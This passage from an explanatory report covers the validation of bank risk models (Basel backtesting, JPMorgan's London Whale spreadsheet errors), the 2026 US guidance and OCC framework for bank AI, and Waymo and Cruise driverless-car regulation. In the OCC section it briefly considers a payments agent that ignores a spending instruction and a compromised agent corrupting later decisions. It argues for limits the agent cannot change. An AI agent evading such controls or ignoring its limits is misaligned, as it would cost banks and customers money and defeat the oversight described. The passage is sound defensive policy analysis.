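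| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate 99% model | Really 98% | Really 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model therefore has a 10.8% chance of landing outside the green zone. Among 20 banks with accurate models, about two would have to explain their results in a typical year. In the yellow zone, a bank can avoid the higher multiplier by showing that its model is sound and that the exceptions were bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, because an accurate model would produce ten or more exceptions only about three times in 10,000.

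The difference between 97% and 99% coverage substantially affects capital. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that should report a VaR of $100 million would report only about $81 million with the 97% model, and its capital requirement would be $243 million instead of $300 million. Such a model produces seven or eight exceptions a year on average, which raises the multiplier to 3.65 or 3.75 and brings the requirement back to roughly $300 million. The committee chose the increases to make this kind of correction. A bank that reports too little risk will therefore probably have to hold extra capital later, while reporting too much raises its requirement immediately.

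Tests of bank trading models also avoid the problem with Volkswagen's roller test, because the supervisor judges the model on real trading days and the bank has to make each forecast before it knows the result.

But a backtest is slow. The 97% model has an exception about every 33 trading days, so it would take around eight months to reach five exceptions. A loss just above the VaR also counts the same as one 50 times larger, although the committee told supervisors to take the size into account. And the backtest relies on the bank to report its daily profits and losses honestly.

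### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. Most went into safe bonds, but a small team in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts that work rather like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. Other traders called one member of the team, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his trades were so large.

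In December 2011 the bank told the team to shrink its portfolio, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014). It also wanted the team to keep trading costs low and remain able to profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt. Iksil proposed buying protection against defaults by riskier companies and paying for some of it by selling protection on safer ones. These trades made the portfolio larger.

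The office had a limit of $95 million on its one-day VaR, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and caused the bank to exceed its limit too. The breach lasted four days. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer then approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the office had a new model.

The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for 27 January. For the same investments, the office's VaR that day was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. Staff had suggested lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million, so the traders had room to buy more. By the end of March the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the debt it insured after subtracting opposite positions.

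On 6 April, when Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported on the trades, the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported. The losses reached $6.2 billion by December, and US and British regulators later imposed about $1.02 billion in penalties.

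### The errors in the spreadsheets

The new model ran on a set of spreadsheets. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who designed it, entered data by hand every trading day, which often took hours. He told the Senate subcommittee that he had never received enough money to build a database that would do it automatically. He did not notice that the results were wrong until April or May.

One formula in the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, according to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*. The sum is twice the average, so dividing by it gives half the correct result. JPMorgan's internal investigation found that this probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved, and so lowered the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) called such errors very common. The model also contained a component that the bank's reviewers had never tested or approved.

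A reviewer could have found these problems without advanced mathematics, by recalculating a few cells by hand or asking why the same investments had suddenly become half as risky. Hagan had predicted in his description of the method that it would produce a higher VaR. He later told the subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model, so he did not know exactly why his gave lower results.

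### How the model won approval

Hagan worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, asked him to build this one, and Hagan said he felt rushed. In December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent his superiors a plan to cut a measure of risk that determines how much capital the bank must hold. More than half of the planned $13 billion reduction would come from changing models, but the VaR model accounted for only $0.5 billion.

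To support the traders' case for the change, Hagan pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded its 95% VaR once in the previous year, when they should have done so on about one day in 20. If the days were independent, an accurate model would have a year like that about three times in a million. So the old model was probably too cautious for the bank as a whole, but that did not show that it was too cautious about this portfolio, much less that the new model was right. The Basel Committee had also warned that fee income can hide trading losses in a backtest if a bank counts it in the daily results.

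JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, found operational and mathematical problems. It called the manual process "error prone" and asked for plans to fix it, but set no deadlines. Staff agreed to start using the model before the review was complete if the January tests looked all right. The bank normally ran old and new models side by side for several months, but this time the reviewers did not compare them, and tested the new one only briefly against past results. The office never automated the spreadsheets, and nobody checked whether it had.

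The traders had been pressing for approval. On the day the bank raised its limit, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the review teams. JPMorgan's investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws.

### Whether the guidance failed

When JPMorgan approved the model, the guidance was nine months old and the bank had ignored much of it. The reviewers had seen the weakness in the spreadsheets and approved the model anyway. The bank did little outcomes analysis before approval and little monitoring afterwards, and the man who built the model also ran it. The bank had done so little validation that it would be unfair to blame the method for missing an error.

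But the guidance depends on banks following it, so supervisors have to notice when a bank does not. JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the new model at the time, and the OCC asked no questions. It examined the bank's control of its VaR models only after the losses, and called that control "unsafe and unsound". Zeissler and colleagues report that the newspaper stories in April surprised the bank's regulators. The bank's managers had found out a little sooner and stopped the trading on 23 March, after the portfolio broke another limit.

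The reviewers also seem to have had too little influence. They were formally independent and had the skill to spot the problems, but the traders wanted the model by the end of January and got it. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of the bank's directors later recommended clearer expectations about the independence and standing of risk staff, and more people with risk expertise in internal audit. Supervisors can tell a bank to give its reviewers influence, but they can't easily tell from outside whether the reviewers have any until they try to refuse something.

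Forensic Legibility also criticizes JPMorgan for letting the people under a limit propose a change to how the bank measured it. The reviewers considered whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to who was asking for it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended investigating models that substantially lower a bank's reported risk, a rule that would have flagged this model on its first day. The rule is a good one for a regulator who cannot list the possible errors, because the size of the drop is enough to start an inquiry.

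An auditor could not have learned everything from written records. In March 2012 Hagan emailed colleagues about dividing the investments between two categories to minimise the capital requirement. One of them phoned to warn him to "not put these things in email". The subcommittee could quote the conversation because British rules required the bank to record calls about trading. Hagan seems to have seen the question as mainly mathematical, and he apologised for causing trouble.

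A correct VaR might not have prevented the losses. By mid-April the office had exceeded one of its other risk limits by more than 1,000%, and nobody had made it sell. In January the bank had responded to an accurate warning, or at worst an overcautious one, by raising the VaR limit, and it might have done so again. But a breach of the whole bank's VaR limit went to Dimon and would have been harder to ignore. The subcommittee also thought the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model, and Dimon told Congress that the model had let the traders take more risk.

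This was also one case at one bank. When validators stop a bad model, no loss or Senate inquiry follows, so the public record probably makes validation look worse than it is.

### What validation depends on

Validators need to know what a model is for. JPMorgan's VaR estimated losses over one day in an ordinary market. It did not measure how much the bank would lose over several months while trying to sell an enormous position to traders who knew it had to sell. Even the old model's estimate of $132 million was a small fraction of the eventual loss. Validators could recognise this limitation of the measure because the bank had stated its purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot state all the model's purposes in advance.

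Validators also need an output they can compare with what actually happened. A loss either exceeds the VaR or doesn't, so two validators with the same figures will count the same number of exceedances. If a model writes a paragraph of advice, the validators first have to agree on what would make it wrong.

Backtesting a model requires frequent and accurate data on outcomes. JPMorgan's traders valued their investments too favourably to hide losses, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. A backtest that used the traders' figures would have made the model look better than it was.

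Estimates of rare outcomes are harder to check. JPMorgan had another model that estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. At the end of February 2012 it put the figure at $6.3 billion, which one of the office's risk managers called "garbage". The actual loss turned out to be very close to that. This was partly luck, because markets were fairly calm that year and the losses came largely from the size of the position. A backtest could not have settled the argument, because at 99% confidence, losses should exceed a one-year estimate only about once a century. Hagan thought it was "madness" to trust the model's estimates of such rare events. His doubt was reasonable, even though dismissing the warning was a costly mistake.

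Finally, validators need access to the model's workings. JPMorgan's investigators could open the spreadsheet, find the bad formula and work out how it had affected the VaR. An AI developer can give an auditor every number inside a neural network, but those numbers aren't labelled with what they compute, so the auditor can't look up a particular formula and check it.

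## General-purpose AI in banks: excluded from model guidance in 2026

Validation depends on a stated purpose, countable outcomes and inside access to the model, which a bank often lacks when it rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer. In April 2026, American supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models with guidance that excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions for its user. In November, the OCC gave its examiners another approach to these systems, based on how much harm each use could do.

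### What changed in April

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance together on 17 April. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies kept effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but replaced the yearly review of every model with timing that depends on the model and its use. They also accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it, as long as the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations, though JPMorgan's traders could easily have claimed such a need in January 2012.

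The definition of a model is now narrower. A model must be "complex" and apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce a quantitative estimate. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies removed "mathematical" theories from the list and excluded software that follows fixed rules and simple arithmetic, including arithmetic in spreadsheets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies wanted the guidance to cover fewer systems. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistics. But a bank could now treat a small spreadsheet that feeds such a model as simple arithmetic, which would leave errors such as dividing by a sum instead of an average outside the guidance.

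The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if a bank handles its models so badly that it breaks a law or engages in an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC used almost the same words about JPMorgan's VaR models, but only after the losses, when it was much easier to call the practice unsafe.

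The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that flags suspicious card payments.

The exclusion creates an odd boundary. Suppose a bank estimates a borrower's chance of default with a statistical formula, then switches to a language model that reads the borrower's accounts and gives a percentage. The bank uses both estimates to make the same decision. Lending laws apply to both methods, but the guidance applies only to the formula.

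### Two readings of the exclusion

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, defends the agencies. It argues that a bank could validate an older credit model before use because the model took defined inputs and followed a documented method. For AI models, the article calls this "nearly impossible", because developers update them continuously and employees apply them to problems that nobody anticipated. It also warns that criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software, and that a bank may be less safe if it must complete an ill-fitting validation before using similar tools in defence.

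The article exaggerates how well banks understood their older models. JPMorgan's reviewers had a documented method and defined inputs but still missed the error. But the article is right about the main difference, because a bank that gives 50,000 employees a general-purpose assistant can't fully say what the assistant is for.

American Banker's more critical article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner, a validator and performance thresholds. Banks now connect several agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and nobody may be responsible for the result. The article cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of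 later decisions within four hours. It is plausible that a compromised agent could affect later decisions this way, but the figure must depend heavily on how the agents were connected, so it is a poor guide to what would happen at a particular bank.

The difficulty of validating these models explains why the agencies excluded them from validation, but not why they excluded them from the rest of the guidance. A bank can keep an inventory of its AI tools, name a person responsible for each one and watch for changes without validating any of them. One question in the critical article is whether banks even know which AI tools their staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. The agencies could have recommended such an inventory in April.

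Instead, the agencies said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC. They do not appear to have published the request by early December, more than seven months later. Some state attorneys general want Congress to intervene. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) describes their position as the opposite of the agencies' approach.

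Supervisors still scrutinized banks' use of AI. By June they were asking about it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their scrutiny, citing six people familiar with the matter. But a bank could not easily prepare for the questions, and two examiners might have asked quite different ones.

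### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

The OCC issued its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The title is a term from an executive order that accompanied a White House accord with AI developers, and it refers to all AI, however modest. The OCC says it prepared the document with AI's help and that a human reviewed and approved it.

The framework deals mainly with the generative and agentic AI that the April guidance excluded. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six "pillars", with human review and cybersecurity each appearing under two.

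| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting |
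| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit |

Much of this appeared in the 2011 guidance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes model risk management as one of many components, and one that a bank may adapt for systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Under the purpose pillar, a bank may record what a system should and should not be used for, which data it can access and when someone should suspend it.

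The resilience pillar is the most useful one for failures that nobody has listed, because a bank can practise responding to a failure without knowing what will cause it. For its more dangerous uses of AI, a bank may test whether it could notice a failure, stop the system and carry on by other means. The pillar also covers AI agents from outside the bank, such as one that a customer sends to move money between accounts.

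### Ranking a use by its consequences

The OCC tells examiners that a bank may rank its uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. The system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

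Suppose, for example, that the agent pays any invoice of up to $50,000 that matches a purchase order, and makes 200 payments a day. A clerk checks the payments every evening.

| | Payments agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A few fixed rules | A large language model |
| What it can do by itself | Send money | Write text in a document |
| Human check | After the payment | Before anyone uses the draft |
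| Undoing a mistake | Often impossible once the money has gone | Correct the draft |
| Largest direct loss in a day | $10 million | None |

A validator could read the agent's rules in ten minutes, but might spend a year on the language model and still not understand it. If the bank ranked the two by complexity, it would put most of its effort into the language model.

The bank can also limit its losses from the agent without knowing how the agent might fail. Suppose the payment system refuses to send more than $500,000 a day for the agent. The bank's direct loss then can't exceed $500,000 in a day, or $1.5 million if the clerk misses the problem for three days. This holds whether the cause is a duplicate invoice, a forged bank account or something nobody has thought of. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. If the bank only instructs the agent to spend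 no more than $500,000, the same fault that causes the bad payments could make it ignore the instruction.

The spending limit also caps the harm from rare failures, which Li and colleagues conceded that sampling can't do. If the agent runs for 300 days without a failure, then by the 3/*n* rule the chance of failure is at most 1% a day, with 95% confidence. The expected loss is then at most 1% of $500,000, or $5,000 a day. Without the limit, the expected loss could be as high as $100,000 a day. The calculation assumes that future days resemble past ones, but even if they don't, the bank can't lose more than $500,000 a day.

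The OCC also gives an example of a method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may consider whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how well it can explain the result and which other systems depend on it. The bank may reassess a use when something important changes. The method resembles Coglianese and Crum's worst-case test.

The higher-risk uses should then get closer human supervision. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. At two minutes per payment, a clerk would need almost seven hours to approve the agent's 200 daily payments. For 10,000 payments a day, the bank would need about 50 clerks, and would probably have someone watch a screen instead. The pressure to drop individual approval is therefore greatest when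 the agent handles the most money. This is another reason to prefer a fixed limit, which works just as well at any volume.

### Consequences that are hard to see

The drafting assistant can influence large lending decisions even though its direct loss in the table is zero. A loan officer might ask it to summarise a company's accounts, and the summary might leave out a lawsuit. If the lending committee relies on that summary to approve a $20 million loan, the assistant has contributed to a decision much larger than any payment the agent could make. American Banker's article defending the exclusion gives a similar example, in which auditors trace a generative AI tool's output through a bank's credit models and into its reserves for bad loans.

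The bank can't rank the assistant correctly without knowing where the assistant's text goes. A spending limit would not help here. The bank could require the loan officer to check each summary against the original accounts, but if the first 200 summaries are accurate, he may stop reading the accounts carefully.

Employees can also put the same software to a new use. Someone with access to the drafting assistant could use it to rank job applicants, and the bank might not find out. The payments agent is easier to confine because the bank can deny it access to other systems. The assistant needs only text to draft documents or rank applicants, so the bank would have to monitor what people ask it. A written statement of permitted use at least makes it clear that the employee broke a rule.

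Small mistakes can also add up. A customer service model that overstates a fee by $3 does little harm to each customer, but it costs two million customers $6 million in total. Banks may therefore want to rank a use by its total effect as well as its worst single error. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

In all these cases, the bank must list the possible consequences of a use instead of its possible failures. That list is short for a payments agent, but when 50,000 people use an assistant as they like, it is nearly as open-ended as the list of failures. Outcome standards for general-purpose AI had the same problem. The ranking works best when the bank gives a model a narrow job and few permissions.

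### Models that the bank cannot inspect

Most banks buy access to general-purpose models rather than train their own, and the developers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in the April guidance that sellers may withhold a model's code, data or methodology, but still considers it sound practice for a bank to learn how the model works, then monitor it and compare its output with real outcomes.

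This is often enough for a conventional model, because a bank doesn't need the seller's formula to compare the credit scores it buys with later defaults. A bank can check a general-purpose model this way only on narrow tasks with a clear right answer, such as reading the total on an invoice.

The developer may also replace the model after the bank has tested it. A bank could ask for advance notice and retest after each update, but a small bank has little power to negotiate. American Banker's critical article reports that contracts commonly cap a seller's liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The bank will therefore often bear the cost of a failure, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but it can't do much about a fault in a model it isn't allowed to examine.

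A supervisor responsible for many banks also has to consider the risk that they fail together. Suppose ten banks use ten unrelated models, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten banks rent the same model and a fault in it affects them all, the chance is 1%. Each bank's own risk is 1% in either case, and the average number of failures is 0.1. But an economy can cope much more easily with one bank that has to stop lending for a week than with ten.

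A bank can't discover that it and its competitors depend on the same AI developer by ranking its own uses, because it doesn't know what the others have bought. A supervisor could find out by asking each bank which models it relies on for important work. But under the OCC's framework, a bank doesn't have to add up the AI risks across its own business. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, since a bad loan is a credit risk whether a person or a model recommended it. That approach is sensible for a single bank, but it could make a shared dependence on one developer harder to notice.

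### What examiners can require

The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and the OCC mostly describes what banks "may" do. A bank that rates its payments agent as low-risk and gives it no spending limit breaks no rule in the framework, but an examiner could still argue that the practice is unsafe.

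*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use tools they already have, so they may not need new rules. Banks also have good reason to prepare for questions they know are coming, even if the answers are voluntary. But other changes have made it harder for examiners to press banks for answers. According to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks and limited their reviews of past activity.

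One argument for these limits is that examiners who write up every missing signature encourage banks to produce paperwork, as auditors did with railway safety cases. But a flaw may not look like a material financial risk until it has caused a loss. In January 2012, JPMorgan's manual data entry seemed to be a minor operational problem in a model awaiting approval. An examiner who had to show that it threatened the bank's finances would probably have let it pass. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

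State regulators acted before the OCC. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released a guide to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. The guide sets out questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). It covers generative AI, which federal model guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*).

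State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Many of these are far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant, and they have the fewest specialists to question an AI developer. A published list of questions could help them decide what to ask before they sign a contract. However, JPMorgan and most of the other largest banks have national charters, so their main supervisor is the OCC.

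## Automated vehicles: limited operation and measured crash rates

Regulators limit where and in what conditions driverless cars may drive. They can do this without knowing how a car might fail, much as a bank can cap what a payments agent spends. Regulators can also count the cars' crashes. Among systems already in use, driverless cars pose the problem closest to that of general-purpose AI, because they rely on neural networks and nobody can list everything that might happen on a public street.

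Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones.

### The operational design domain

A car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive itself. One car's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in light rain but not in snow. The firm has to show that the car is safe inside the domain. The car must not drive itself anywhere else, so nobody has to work out how it would handle an icy mountain road.

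Regulators can relax limits on automated vehicles in stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. Waymo's permit in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose until November 2025, when the DMV approved a much larger area, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In August 2026 the CPUC approved an updated passenger safety plan for a wider area and a new type of vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

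Waymo also expands its service in stages within the limits of its permit. When it opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, it began with a selected group of riders, according to KGO's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025).

Each stage provides evidence for the next while exposing fewer people to the risk. But the evidence only partly carries over. For example, a million miles on city streets reveal little about how a car will react to a closed lane at 65 miles per hour.

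A fixed boundary is easy to enforce because the car's software can track its location and reject routes that cross the boundary. Other boundaries change, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if they are already inside. But a road crew may put out cones without reporting the closure electronically, so the car has to detect it.

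### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. The two researchers, who worked at the RAND Corporation, started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With each mile counted as one trial, the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound gives the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death for 95% confidence:

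*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers can take much longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. That would take 500 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Fewer than four million miles without an injury would show that a car's rate of reported injuries is no worse than the human rate.

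Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that automated vehicles were safe before release. They recommended other kinds of evidence, such as simulation, along with pilot schemes and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. California's staged permits work roughly this way.

The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as the researcher Lorenzo Strigini noted in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo, however, keeps changing its software, vehicles and territory.

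### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo analysed the cars' crashes itself, using reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo takes the human figures from police records and adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

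| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, although Waymo's rate was higher than theirs in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's advantage on city streets is therefore very likely real, though its size depends on which crashes one counts.

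According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. They knew of 50 such crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise, but without mileage, that count can't show whether Cruise was safe.

The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A regulator may want driverless cars to match a careful driver instead. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with careful drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

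The analysis can show much less about deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate includes such crashes too. That rate also covers freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

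At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths on average, or about 0.5 if Waymo's death rate were 82% lower. Chance could easily hide a difference between such small numbers, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to test deaths separately. The injury record makes a lower death rate likely, since drunk driving and speeding cause both injuries and deaths. But a rare software fault could kill someone without first causing many minor injuries.

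Waymo also pools the crashes from all its software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few to compare. The pooled rate is good evidence about the overall service, but only weak evidence about a recent update. For new releases, Waymo relies on its own safety case, which it completes before the software goes on the road.

### Driving into closed lanes

According to SFist (2026), a passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area posted in May 2026 that his Waymo had driven through cones on a closed freeway and sped past construction trucks with the police behind it. Waymo stopped using freeways that month after several of its cars entered closed sections. It later returned to them in stages, starting with Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

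On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV attributed the ban to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures.

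Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and its cars had hit nothing. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only to California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By 30 November the company had issued two more safety recalls, both on the same day, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

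None of this could have appeared in Waymo's crash comparison, which leaves out freeways and counts only collisions. The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If a Waymo had seriously injured or killed a road worker and the comparison had included the crash, the reduction in such crashes would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

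Road works are a foreseeable hazard. Waymo had known about the problem since at least May and had tried to fix it, but its engineers could not list every arrangement of cones, trucks and flashing lights that the software might mishandle.

The cars also make the same mistakes. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well get it right, but three Waymos entered the same closure. In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymos hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software misjudged where the pickup would go. The collisions led to Waymo's first recall.

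A regulator could look for warning signs that come before a crash, as offshore regulators do when they count gas leaks. For driverless cars, a useful measure would be how often they enter closed lanes per 1,000 closures they encounter. The federal reporting order covers crashes, so it would miss a car that drove through a work zone without hitting anything. NHTSA (2026) proposed renewing the reporting requirements while reducing the burden on companies.

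Still, the limits on where the cars could drive proved useful because the DMV could remove freeways from the permit without shutting down the whole service. It did so six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026).

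### What Cruise did not tell the regulator

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured.

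Cruise's software pulled the car over after a collision as a safety measure, because a car is usually safer at the side of the road than in the middle of it. Cruise's engineers had not prepared the software for a collision that left a person under the car.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another government agency.

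On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits mattered more than the fines, which were trivial for a company that had spent billions of dollars.

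The DMV had strong authority and used it quickly once it knew what had happened, but Cruise held the video and the car's data. Cruise first said that a human driver had caused the crash and that the driverless car had braked as it should.

Waymo's figures also depend on reports that Waymo files. An injury crash usually leaves other evidence, such as a police report or hospital record, so hiding one would be risky. But if a car drives through an empty work zone at night, the only record may be in the company's logs.

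### The UN and British rules

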